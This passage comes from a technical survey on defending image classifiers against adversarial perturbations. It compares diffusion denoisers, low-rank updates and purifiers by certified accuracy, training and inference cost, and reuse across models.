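| σ = 1.0 | None (frozen) | 38.6% | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| σ = 1.0 | Random noise | 61.6% | 48.6% | 37.6% |
| σ = 1.0 | Worst-case noise | 60.0% | 49.0% | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on denoised images, whichever kind of noise is used. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, training with random noise added almost 20 points, and using worst-case noise added another 4. Worst-case noise raised clean accuracy in one case and lowered it in two, but the margin of error with 500 test images is about 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

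On ImageNet, the two steps contributed equally to the 10-point gain at radius 1.0. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 73% with the frozen classifier, 76% after training on random noise and 79% after training on worst-case noise. At σ = 1.0 and radius 0.5, training on worst-case noise did slightly worse than training on random noise (60% against 62%), but differences this small mean little with only 100 test images.

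### Training a low-rank update on images that keep their class

Jang and colleagues take almost the opposite approach with FT-CADIS. They call a denoised image hallucinated if it no longer shows its original class, and they argue that training on such images teaches the classifier false associations, so their method leaves them out. For each training image x with label y, it makes M noisy copies, denoises them and keeps only those that the classifier currently labels y. If none qualify, it keeps the copy with the highest score for y. It repeats the selection at every step, so the selection changes as the classifier improves.

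The first loss is the ordinary classification loss on the copies that remain:

L₁ = (1/M) · Σ over kept copies of −log F(x̂ᵢ)_y.

The second loss adds adversarial training, but only for images whose M copies all keep their class. It searches near each denoised copy for the image that changes the prediction most:

L₂ = maxᵢ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of KL(F(x̂ᵢ + δ), F̄).

F̄ is the average prediction over the M copies, KL measures the difference between two predictions, and ρ limits the search. The full loss is L₁ + λL₂, where λ weights the adversarial part. The search alters the denoised image directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the denoiser, unlike in the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues.

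#### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues add rank-4 updates to two attention matrices in each block of a ViT-B and also train the classification head. They report training 0.9 million weights, or 1% of the classifier. About 769,000 of these are in the head and about 147,000 are in the low-rank matrices, so most of the trained weights are not part of the low-rank update.

The table compares FT-CADIS with the frozen system of Carlini and colleagues at the same noise levels. Both use the same diffusion model and 1,000 test images.

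| Noise | System | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | Frozen BEiT-large | 82.8% | 71.1% | – | – |
| σ = 0.25 | FT-CADIS, ViT-B | 81.1% | 71.9% | – | – |
| σ = 0.5 | Frozen BEiT-large | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | – |
| σ = 0.5 | FT-CADIS, ViT-B | 77.0% | 69.3% | 60.1% | – |
| σ = 1.0 | Frozen BEiT-large | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| σ = 1.0 | FT-CADIS, ViT-B | 66.2% | 60.7% | 54.0% | 39.4% |

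At σ = 0.25, the two systems perform almost equally. FT-CADIS gains 5.8 points at radius 1.0 with no loss of clean accuracy, and 9.9 points at radius 2.0 with clean accuracy 6.2 points higher. The update helps most when the noise is heaviest and denoised images least resemble real ones.

The two systems also use different classifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the update. BEiT-large is much larger than the ViT-B, which suggests the comparison understates the benefit of training. But the ViT-B had learned from two billion captioned images before its ImageNet training, and Jang and colleagues don't report how it performs frozen behind the denoiser.

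Training 1% of a ViT-B's weights with a low-rank update worked almost as well as fine-tuning all of them. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, was 1.001 with the low-rank update and 1.013 with full fine-tuning.

#### Which parts of the method matter

The other ablations are on CIFAR-10, where Jang and colleagues fine-tune the whole ViT-B. The table gives results at σ = 1.0.

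| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on all denoised images | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| FT-CADIS | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| First loss uses all copies | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Second loss uses all images | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Selection fixed at the start | 53.4% | 38.2% | 27.3% | 16.4% |

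Without the restriction on the second loss, the classifier does no better than guessing among ten classes. Selecting copies for the first loss has a much less certain benefit. It raises accuracy at radius 1.0 by 1.3 points, which is less than the margin of error for 1,000 images, and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. The drop in clean accuracy is the opposite of what one would expect if hallucinated images taught the classifier false associations. A likely reason is that the classifier's own predictions determine which copies count as hallucinated. Some of the copies it gets wrong may still contain traces of the right class, and leaving them out removes examples from which it could learn to use those traces.

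FT-CADIS therefore gets most of its extra robustness from adversarial training, with the usual loss of clean accuracy. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 68.6%. Using eight copies per image instead of one had a similar effect. In the main CIFAR-10 results at the same noise level, FT-CADIS had a clean accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 77.0% for a frozen ViT-B and 81.5% for the ordinary fine-tuning of Carlini and colleagues. At radius 1.0, their certified accuracies were 39.9%, 32.1% and 35.5%, respectively.

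FT-CADIS, which avoids the hardest images, and the worst-case noise method, which seeks them out, both beat ordinary fine-tuning in their designers' own tests of certified accuracy. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the worst-case noise method did better than FT-CADIS both on clean images (75.2% against 68.8%) and at radius 1.0 (46.6% against 38.3%). But ordinary fine-tuning reached 42.8% at that radius in Hedayatnia and colleagues' experiments, so other training settings or the choice of test images must explain part of the difference.

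### Whether the two designs complement each other

Combining a denoiser with fine-tuning works better than using a denoiser alone. Carlini and colleagues and Hedayatnia and colleagues both found that fine-tuning improved certified accuracy with the same classifier and denoiser, and ordinary fine-tuning also improved clean accuracy. FT-CADIS suggests that a small update is enough to get most of this benefit.

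The evidence that a denoiser helps an adapted model is weaker. The closest comparison is between FT-CADIS, which uses a denoiser, and CAF, Deng and colleagues' method, which trains a low-rank update on noisy images without one. With a ViT-B on ImageNet, FT-CADIS is ahead by 6.5 points at radius 1.0 and 5.2 points at radius 2.0. But FT-CADIS also uses an adversarial loss and a differently pretrained ViT-B, and nobody has trained the same update on the same classifier with and without a denoiser.

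In theory, a denoiser isn't necessary. A denoiser followed by a classifier is one way to classify noisy images, so the best possible classifier of noisy images must be at least as accurate. In practice, a low-rank update with 147,000 weights can't learn everything that a diffusion model with 552 million weights has learned about natural images. The two methods complement each other because the denoiser supplies this knowledge and the update corrects for the denoiser's systematic errors, but neither can restore information that the noise has destroyed.

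### What the owner loses by changing the classifier

The combination gives up several advantages of putting a denoiser in front of an untouched model. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for customers who only have API access. They also train a separate update for each noise level σ, whereas the owner of a frozen classifier can change σ without training.

The tuned classifier may not work well without the denoiser either. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Hedayatnia and colleagues report its accuracy on ordinary images that haven't gone through the noise and denoising steps, but Fu and Wang's noise-trained model apparently scored only 3.9% on such images. An owner who wants to switch the defense off should keep the original classification head, because subtracting BA restores only the matrices.

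One can instead adapt the denoiser and leave the classifier unchanged. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that a purifier fine-tuned with one Wide-ResNet also protected a larger Wide-ResNet and a ResNet-50 without retraining. A classifier trained on one denoiser's output, by contrast, has adapted to that denoiser's errors.

Jeong and Shin also leave the classifier frozen. They fine-tune the diffusion model to give consistent outputs when the original image is recoverable and varied ones when it isn't, then combine several noise levels in a cascade. The system first takes a vote at the highest σ and returns the winning class if its share exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it tries the next lower σ, where the image is easier to recognize. The certificate has to cover the earlier stages because an attacker might push a wrong class over the threshold at one of them. The certified radius is the smaller of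 the usual radius at the stage that returned the class and the distance within which no other class could pass the threshold at an earlier stage.

In one experiment, this raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. However, Jang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet suggests that leaving the classifier frozen leads to much lower certified accuracy at large radii. With a ViT-B in both systems, the cascade had 69.0% clean accuracy and 14.6% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, while FT-CADIS had 66.2% and 39.4%. A better frozen classifier closes part of this gap, since BEiT-large reaches 29.5% certified accuracy at the same radius with no training.

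## Parameters, training effort and inference time

A defense has four separate resource requirements: the weights to train, the weights to keep in memory, the computation for training and the computation for each prediction. Papers often use the number of trained weights to represent all four. This is misleading because a ready-made diffusion model needs no further training but slows down every prediction, while a low-rank update has to be trained but can then run without extra computation.

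### Weights to train

Fu and Wang give the following counts for defenses built around a ViT-B. The last two columns show the ratio of each count to the diffusion denoiser's count and to the small convolutional denoiser's count.

| What the owner trains | Weights | Relative to diffusion denoiser | Relative to small denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank update, rank 2 | 0.081M | 1/648 | 1/7 |
| Deep prompts, 100 tokens | 0.929M | 1/57 | 1.7 |
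| Bottleneck adapters | 3.39M | 1/15 | 6.1 |
| Small convolutional denoiser (DnCNN) | 0.558M | 1/94 | 1 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 52.5M | 1 | 94 |
| The whole ViT-B | 86.6M | 1.6 | 155 |

Prompts and adapters train more weights than the small convolutional denoiser. Only the low-rank update comes close to either of the savings reported for all three methods: 1,000 times fewer trained weights than diffusion denoisers and 10 times fewer than small convolutional ones.

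Even the 7-fold saving depends on the number of classes. Rank-2 updates to two matrices in each of 12 blocks have 73,728 weights, and a classification head for ten classes has 7,690. The total is 81,418, which matches the table. A head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 769,000 weights, so training it along with the updates means training about 843,000 weights, more than the small denoiser has. Leaving the head frozen would avoid this, but the ImageNet methods of Deng and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues both train it.

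A more basic problem with the comparison to diffusion denoisers is that Carlini and colleagues used ready-made diffusion models and trained no weights. If we count the diffusion model's original training, we should also count the ViT-B's pretraining.

### Weights to keep in memory

The diffusion denoiser clearly adds more weights than the adapter. Deng and colleagues list 304.7 million weights for a ViT-L with their adapter, compared with 857 million for a classifier of similar size and its diffusion denoiser. On CIFAR-10, where the diffusion model is much smaller, the denoiser and a ViT-B together have about 137 million weights, of which 87 million belong to the ViT-B.

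A small denoiser such as DnCNN adds only 0.6% to the weights of a ViT-B. Adapters aren't always small. For example, the ResNet-18 encoder that Deng and colleagues attach to a ResNet-110 has several times as many weights as the model it adapts.

### Computation for training

Training a low-rank update with a thousandth as many weights as the model saves only about a third of the computation needed to train the whole model. Each training step has three parts that take roughly equal computation: running the network forward, passing the gradient back from layer to layer, and calculating how to change each weight. A low-rank update avoids nearly all of the third part, but the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the updates in the early blocks.

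Let c be the cost of running the classifier once on a batch of images, and d the cost of running the denoiser once. The methods then compare roughly as follows:

| Training method | Cost per batch |
|---|---|
| Low-rank update on noisy images | 2c |
| Whole classifier on noisy images | 3c |
| Denoiser with pixel loss | 3d |
| Denoiser with stability objective | 3d + 3c |
| Low-rank update with seven-step attacks | 16c |
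| Whole classifier with seven-step attacks | 17c |
| Denoiser with seven-step attacks on the composed network | 17d + 16c |

The stability objective adds 3c of compute to the pixel loss because it runs the classifier forward twice and backpropagates through it once. In adversarial training, each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, so seven steps take 14c before any weights are updated. The low-rank update therefore reduces total compute by only about 6%, but it still saves memory because common optimizers store extra numbers for each weight they train.

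Salman and colleagues report their denoisers' training times on one P100 GPU for CIFAR-10 and four V100s for ImageNet.

| Denoiser and dataset | Pixel loss | Extra time for a stability stage | Stability from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 hours | 0.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Wider DnCNN, CIFAR-10 | 3.1 hours | 0.8 hours | 26.0 hours |
| MemNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 hours | 0.7 hours | 20.8 hours |
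| DnCNN, ImageNet with ResNet-50 | 8.8 hours | 42.3 hours | – |

On ImageNet, running the classifier alongside the denoiser made each pass through the training images only about 20% slower. The stability stage took longer than the pixel stage mainly because it made 20 passes instead of 5. At the same speed, the 600 passes used on CIFAR-10 would have taken 53 days. These times are for a single noise level, and each additional level adds the same amount.

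Training Fu and Wang's low-rank update probably takes less computation per image than training DnCNN. By a rough count, each noisy ImageNet picture requires about 35 billion multiplications for the low-rank update and 84 billion for DnCNN with pixel loss. The total training computation also depends on how many images each method needs.

Generating attacks can also take up most of a purifier's training time, as Collaert and colleagues found with FlowPure. They point out that the attacks depend only on the classifier, so one could compute them in advance. This would save time, but the purifier would still train only on oblivious attacks, which don't take the purifier into account.

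Combining a denoiser with a low-rank update requires the computation of both. Jang and colleagues train few weights, but each training image still requires several runs of a diffusion model and often a multi-step attack.

### Computation for each prediction

A low-rank update adds no computation at inference time once the owner has merged BA into W. For Fu and Wang's rank-2 update, the merge takes about 28 million multiplications, less than 0.2% of what a ViT-B needs to classify one image. *S-LoRA* (2023), which describes a system for running many low-rank updates at once, contrasts merged updates with adapters and prompts, which do add computation.

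The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much computation a defense adds, because networks use some weights far more often than others. A ViT-B uses the weights in its blocks once for each of 197 tokens, or about 17.6 billion multiplications for a 224 × 224 image. DnCNN keeps the image at full size, so it uses its weights once for each of 50,176 pixels. The next table gives estimates calculated from the layer sizes.

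| Addition to a ViT-B | Weights trained | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank update, merged | 0.081M | None |
| Low-rank update, not merged | 0.081M | Under 0.1% |
| Bottleneck adapters | 3.39M | About 4% |
| Deep prompts, 100 tokens | 0.929M | About 54% |
| Small convolutional denoiser | 0.558M | About 160% |

The small denoiser, DnCNN, has 0.6% as many weights as the ViT-B classifier but needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications at the classifier's input resolution. On CIFAR-10, DnCNN can clean the original 32 × 32 image before the owner enlarges it for the ViT-B, which adds only about 3% to the classifier's multiplications. Prompts also add a lot of computation for their size, because every block has to process 297 tokens instead of 197.

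Inference time isn't exactly proportional to the number of multiplications either. A GPU is fast because it does many operations at once, but an adapter can't start until the layer before it has finished. Hu and colleagues measured a noticeable delay from adapters in GPT-2, a language model, even when the adapters were very small. They note that the delay matters most for short inputs that need an immediate answer. *zFLoRA* (2025) reports that an unmerged low-rank update also adds significant overhead to the original layer in a single-layer simulation.

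These delays should matter less in randomized smoothing, where the system can classify many noisy copies at once and keep the GPU busy. A diffusion denoiser still slows inference there, because it is a large network that has to process every copy.

### The cost of certifying one ImageNet picture

Suppose a model's owner certifies its prediction for one image using 10,000 noisy copies. With the diffusion denoiser, each copy passes through a network of 552 million parameters and then a ViT-B of 87 million, whereas with a merged low-rank update it passes through only the ViT-B.

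Carlini and colleagues report that their denoiser and BEiT-large take 1.5 seconds "per image" on an A100 GPU at a batch size of 32. At that rate, certifying an image with 10,000 copies would take over four hours. The figure is more likely the time for a whole batch, which works out to 0.047 seconds per copy and about 8 minutes for the certification. That would be close to the time per run that Nguyen and colleagues measured for DiffPure on a newer H100. DiffPure runs a diffusion model 100 times per image and took 4.13 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds per run. Using ViT-B instead of BEiT-large would shorten the certification slightly.

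*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ImageNet model classifies an image in 0.005 seconds, which is a rough guide to the time a classifier takes alone. With a diffusion purifier in front, the time rises to 5.11 seconds.

| | Denoiser and ViT-B | Adapted ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used for each copy | 639M | 87M |
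| Network runs for 10,000 copies | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Estimated time | About 8 minutes | Under 1 minute |

The estimates combine measurements on different models and GPUs, so only the approximate ratio is meaningful. The adapted classifier is probably at least nine times as fast, and the ratio could be higher because GPUs classify images more efficiently in batches than one at a time.

Multi-step denoising is far slower than one-shot denoising. Running DiffPure on all 10,000 copies at 4.13 seconds each would take about 11.5 hours. One-shot denoising makes certification with a large diffusion model practical.

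Voting is slow with both designs, though. At 0.005 seconds per copy, the adapted classifier needs 50 seconds to certify a picture, over ten times as long as DiffPure takes to purify one without a certificate. An owner who wants only the smoothed label and not a large certified radius can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, the estimates fall to about 5 seconds with the denoiser and half a second without it.

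On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 images per second. At that speed, processing the 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes two weeks on a single GPU. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 because they had limited computing resources, and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) did the same.

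A customer with API access has to send every noisy copy to the provider. When Salman and colleagues certified Microsoft's Azure vision service, they compared 100 copies per image with 1,000. Using 1,000 copies gave better certificates but required ten times as many queries, a number that a faster denoiser wouldn't reduce.

### Fast purifiers

For purifiers without a certificate, the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of denoising steps. Several recent methods reduce this number to one or a few. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) introduced OSCP in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*. OSCP adds noise to a compressed version of the image and removes it in a single step. To build it, they trained Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to go directly from a noisy image to a clean one.

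OSCP trains only a low-rank update inside the denoiser. Training takes 20,000 steps with four images each, or about two passes through 40,000 images. Each step also includes an attack on a ResNet-50, so the purifier learns to remove adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise.

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) uses a similar design and the same number of training steps, but with 100-step attacks instead of 10-step ones. It guides the denoiser with outlines extracted from the image at several levels of blur, which preserves detail and requires no extra training.

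The table shows how long different purifiers take for one ImageNet picture, as timed in three papers.

| Purifier | Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 11 s | 53 s | 4.1 s |
| GDMP | 9 s | 43 s | – |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight rounds | – | – | 47.0 s |
| OSCP | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | – |
| DBLP | – | 0.2 s | – |
| NADD | – | – | 1.1 s |

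DiffPure's reported time varies 13-fold between papers, so only times from the same paper are comparable. DBLP is four times as fast as OSCP in Huang and colleagues' own test, even though its 0.2 seconds is longer than the 0.1 seconds Lei, Yam and colleagues report for OSCP. Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD as 47 times faster than the previous best purifier. In their measurements, it is about 43 times as fast as Lee and Kim's purifier but only about four times as fast as DiffPure.

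*CLIPure* (2025) purifies CLIP's embedding of the image rather than the pixels, and the embedding is much smaller than the image. On CIFAR-10, its fastest version takes 1.14 times as long as CLIP without a defense, while the other purification methods in the comparison take between 28 and about 6,200 times as long. For speech, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds learned noise instead of denoising, which takes about 14 milliseconds per second of audio.

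A purifier with fewer steps also takes less compute to attack, because the attacker backpropagates through one run of the denoiser for each gradient instead of DiffPure's hundred or so. The defender should therefore use the time saved to test the purifier with stronger attacks.

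## Reuse when the downstream models change

Because a denoiser outputs an image, it can go in front of any model that accepts the same kind of image. An adapter works on the internal features of one model. A low-rank update made for a ViT-B doesn't fit a ResNet. It is also unlikely to work in a second ViT-B with independently trained weights, because the same coordinate of a token vector can represent different things in the two networks.

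The table shows what the owner has to retrain after different changes.

| What changes | Diffusion denoiser | Denoiser tuned to one classifier | Adapter or low-rank update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Nothing | Possibly the denoiser | The adapter |
| Task, with the same backbone | Nothing | Possibly the denoiser | The head, possibly the adapter |
| Noise level σ | Nothing | The denoiser | The adapter |
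| Kind of image | The denoiser | The denoiser | The adapter |
| Attack, within a certified radius | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Attack, without a certificate | Possibly the denoiser | Possibly the denoiser | Possibly the adapter |

A system with a denoiser in front of the model still runs when the downstream models change, but it may not work equally well. The diffusion denoiser that Belousov and colleagues put in front of DINOv2 hurt depth estimation much more than classification.

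The certificate row also assumes that the attack is still measured in the ℓ2 norm. Salman and colleagues note that other norms require other kinds of noise, such as uniform noise for ℓ1. The denoiser must then be trained to remove that noise, and an adapter would have to be trained to recognize images that contain it.

A new task is less of a disadvantage for adapters than it appears from the table, because the owner has to fine-tune the model for it anyway. Fu and Wang found that fine-tuning once on noisy images from the new dataset worked about as well as adapting first to the dataset and then to the noise.

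### Denoisers trained with substitute classifiers

Salman and colleagues tested whether substitute classifiers ("surrogates") could provide the gradients that the stability objective needs. On ImageNet, they protected a ResNet-50 with denoisers trained on a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, they protected a ResNet-110 with denoisers trained on 14 other classifiers with many different designs. The table gives certified accuracy.

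| Radius | ImageNet, real classifier | ImageNet, surrogate | CIFAR-10, real classifier | CIFAR-10, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 48% | 56% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 19% | 28% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 12% | 19% | 13% |

On ImageNet, using a surrogate lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 2 points. The drop was 3 points when the protected model was a ResNet-18, and there was no drop for a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the same radius fell by half.

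The ImageNet experiment was an easy test of transfer, because the surrogates and the protected classifier belong to the same family. Its denoisers had also started with pixel training, unlike the best ones for CIFAR-10, so they were less specialized.

### Why tuning a denoiser can hurt transfer

The stability objective rewards any change to the image that helps the training classifier. Some of these changes, such as restoring an animal's outline, should help every classifier. Others add patterns that only the training classifier responds to, so their benefit disappears when the owner switches models. The joint adversarial training method described earlier adds a pixel loss for this reason.

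The number of surrogates Salman and colleagues needed fits this explanation. Denoisers first trained on pixels worked about as well with a single Wide-ResNet as with all 14 surrogates, while those trained from scratch on the stability objective needed all 14, especially at high noise levels. With many surrogates, a pattern that suits only one of them does little to lower the loss. At σ = 0.5 and small radii, a denoiser trained only on pixels protected the unseen ResNet-110 better than one trained from scratch on the stability objective.

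A denoiser tuned with one classifier can still protect others. The purifier in *AMRM-Pure* protected two classifiers it had not been fine-tuned with, although all three were convolutional networks of related designs. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders also worked across classifiers, but only against adversarial images made before the autoencoders were added.

A ready-made diffusion model avoids the problem because its training involves no classifier. Carlini and colleagues got good results on CIFAR-10 using the same diffusion denoiser with a Wide-ResNet and a vision transformer. This is the best evidence that one denoiser can work with very different classifiers.

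### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tested their denoisers on image-labeling services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. They treated each service's highest-confidence label as its answer. On all four services, both pixel-trained and surrogate-trained denoisers gave better certificates than smoothing without a denoiser, and the surrogate-trained ones generally did best.

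The experiments used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, at σ = 0.25. The largest certifiable radius was therefore about 0.37, and small differences between the denoisers could be due to chance.

### Whether a shared denoiser is a shared weakness

If several classifiers use the same denoiser, an attack on the denoiser might work against all of them. In the earlier linear example, the flawed denoiser computes (x₁ + 20x₃, 0, 0), and the attack adds about (−0.0025, 0, −0.0499) to the image (1, 0, 0). The denoiser then outputs a blank image, (0, 0, 0), to whichever classifier follows it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use.

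This is still a hypothesis for real denoisers. The closest evidence comes from the transfer tests of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who kept the classifier fixed and changed the purifier. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, and the researchers warn that switching randomly between purifiers may therefore not stop an attacker. A direct test would attack a denoiser with one classifier behind it, then try the resulting images on the same denoiser with a different classifier. It would also need to measure how well attacks transfer between the two classifiers without a denoiser, since adversarial examples often transfer anyway.

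Separate adapters may share weaknesses too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks also transfer between adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differ. Ten adapters trained with the same method could be vulnerable to some of the same images. With randomized smoothing, each system has its own certificate, which holds even if the systems share a denoiser.

### One robust encoder for several tasks

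An adapter can serve several tasks if they all use the same encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into an embedding. Let φ be the frozen encoder and φ′ the encoder with an adapter. The owner trains the adapter so that φ′(x + δ) stays close to φ(x) for every allowed perturbation δ. If a task computes a score v · φ(x), the attack and the adapter together can change that score by at most

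‖v‖₂ · ‖φ′(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂.

When the adapted model's features stay close to the original ones, all the existing heads continue to work and none needs its own adapter. FARE, a robust version of CLIP's image encoder, follows the same idea. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used FARE and two other robust encoders in a vision-language model without changing its language model.

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, apply a similar method to encoders that place images, video, audio and other inputs in one embedding space. They leave the encoder unchanged and put a small network h after it for each type of input. First, h learns to reproduce the encoder's output on clean inputs, which gives a reference version h₀. It then trains on attacked inputs, in one version of the method by minimizing

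‖h(φ(x + δ)) − h₀(φ(x))‖₂².

Training took under three hours on one GPU for most input types and about 16 hours for video. Because h returns embeddings in the original space, the same network works for retrieval and for classification with different lists of classes.

The method is cheap, but there is little evidence that it makes models robust. For the encoder UniBind, ImageNet accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0.3% to 5.3% at best. The results for thermal images look much better, but they are not believable as measurements of robustness:

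| Perturbation | Encoder alone | With h trained on class labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| 2/255 | 8.9% | 93.0% |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 98.6% |

A proper attack can't raise accuracy above the clean level, because the attacker could leave the image unchanged. The test images were probably made by attacking the encoder without h. The thermal dataset has only two classes, person and background, and the strongest attack makes the encoder misclassify 99.8% of images. A network that learned to detect attacked images and flip the encoder's prediction would score almost 100%. An attacker who included h in the attack would probably do far more damage.

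### Low-rank updates as security patches

In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) propose distributing low-rank updates like software patches. When someone discovers a new attack, the model's owner trains a small update against it and sends only that update to the cars or other devices that already have the model.

They tested this on traffic signs with ViT-B and Swin-B. For each model, they trained five rank-16 updates against five attacks: a single-step gradient attack, PGD, AutoAttack, and square and round stickers on the image. The table gives accuracy for ViT-B.

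| Updates in use | Clean | PGD | Square sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 75.1% | 89.1% | 73.7% |
| PGD only | 99.0% | 98.4% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Square sticker only | 99.0% | 75.8% | 98.5% | 75.4% |
| All five, trained separately and merged | 59.3% | 53.1% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| All five, trained in sequence | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The PGD update also helped against AutoAttack, which is partly based on PGD, but the sticker update did almost nothing against either attack. Merging all five separately trained updates ruined the model. Training them in sequence, freezing the earlier updates and training each new one on top of them, worked much better. The order made almost no difference, but each update depends on the ones before it, so the owner can't assume that removing an early one is safe.

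These results show that updates can be stacked, but not that they would stop a determined attacker. Neddo and colleagues computed the training attacks against the model without the new update. They apparently computed the test attacks the same way, which would make the test oblivious. The attacks also seem to have been weak. The undefended ViT-B kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while ordinary ViT-B models scored 0% in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang, Ding and Wang. Clean accuracy also rose with the updates, whereas training against strong attacks usually lowers it.

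### One backbone for several noise levels

Deng and colleagues combine adapters to cover several noise levels with one frozen backbone. They train one adapter for each of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, then give the classification head the sum

3z(x) + a₁(x) + a₂(x) + a₃(x),

where z is the frozen feature extractor and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the adapters. They then fine-tune the adapters and the head on all three noise levels. On ImageNet, average accuracy over the three levels was 59.27%, compared with 42.25% for a single adapter trained on mixed noise. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 97.2% and 94.3%.

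Randomized smoothing allows the matching adapter to be loaded, which gives a higher average on ImageNet (62.4%) than combining three adapters this way. Loading one is probably also faster, because a low-rank update changes what the transformer's blocks compute, so combining three seems to require running the transformer three times.

### A count for ten classifiers

Suppose a company has ten separately trained ViT-B classifiers for ImageNet and wants to certify all of them at one noise level. It can use one denoiser for all ten or train ten low-rank updates, each with its own classification head.

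| | Diffusion denoiser | Small denoiser (DnCNN) | Ten low-rank updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weights | 552M | 0.56M | 8.4M |
| Storage at 4 bytes per weight | 2.2 GB | 2.2 MB | 34 MB |
| Training runs | None | 1 | 10 |
| Systems to validate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra training runs for an eleventh classifier | None | None | 1 |

The company would need about 655 classifiers before their updates took up as much space as the shared diffusion denoiser. The small denoiser takes up less space than a single update with its head. If the heads stay frozen, the ten updates total only 0.74 million weights, and the small denoiser saves space only with eight or more classifiers.

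Sharing one denoiser across classifiers can save a lot of training. By the rough count given earlier, training the small denoiser on pixel error takes about 2.4 times as much computation per image as training one low-rank update. If both need the same number of images, training one shared denoiser takes less computation than training a separate update for each classifier once there are three or more classifiers.

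Reuse saves more training time when denoisers are trained on the stability objective. Based on training times from Salman and colleagues, tailoring denoisers to ten ResNet-50 classifiers would take about 432 hours on four GPUs, even if every denoiser starts from the same pixel-trained one. Training one denoiser with a ResNet-18 surrogate takes about 45 hours.

The company still has to validate all ten systems, measuring clean and certified accuracy, whether it uses a shared denoiser or adapters, because a denoiser may work well with nine classifiers and poorly with the tenth. With a shared denoiser, it can denoise each noisy copy once and pass the result to all ten classifiers. Suppose it uses 500 test images with 10,000 noisy copies each, and takes 0.042 seconds to denoise a copy and 0.005 seconds to classify it. Validation then takes about 5 days on one GPU, or 27 days if the company denoises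 the copies again for each classifier. Ten adapted classifiers would take about 3 days.

If the company replaces a classifier, it must validate that system again under either design, and with adapters it must also train a new adapter. Replacing the shared denoiser means validating all ten systems again, while replacing an adapter means validating only one.

### Models available only through an API

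Customers with only API access can't add an adapter to the model or get the gradients needed to train one, so they can only change the images. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Pixel prompts partly get around the problem. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024) describes a small network that turns each image into a pattern of the same size. The customer adds this pattern to the image before sending it to the API. To train the network's weights φ without gradients from the API, the customer changes all of them slightly at random and compares two results:

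ĝ = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ,

where L is the loss calculated from the API's answers, c is a small number and Δ is a random list of +1s and −1s. Each estimate takes two queries per image, however many weights the network has.

But the estimate is very noisy. If the true gradient has n entries of equal size, the typical error in each entry is √(n − 1) times as large as the entry. With 10,000 weights, the error is about 100 times as large, so training needs many steps for the errors to average out. Training fewer parameters reduces the noise. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) write prompts for vision-language models in a low-rank form and limit the size of the estimated gradients. They report 48% better query efficiency than the best alternative.

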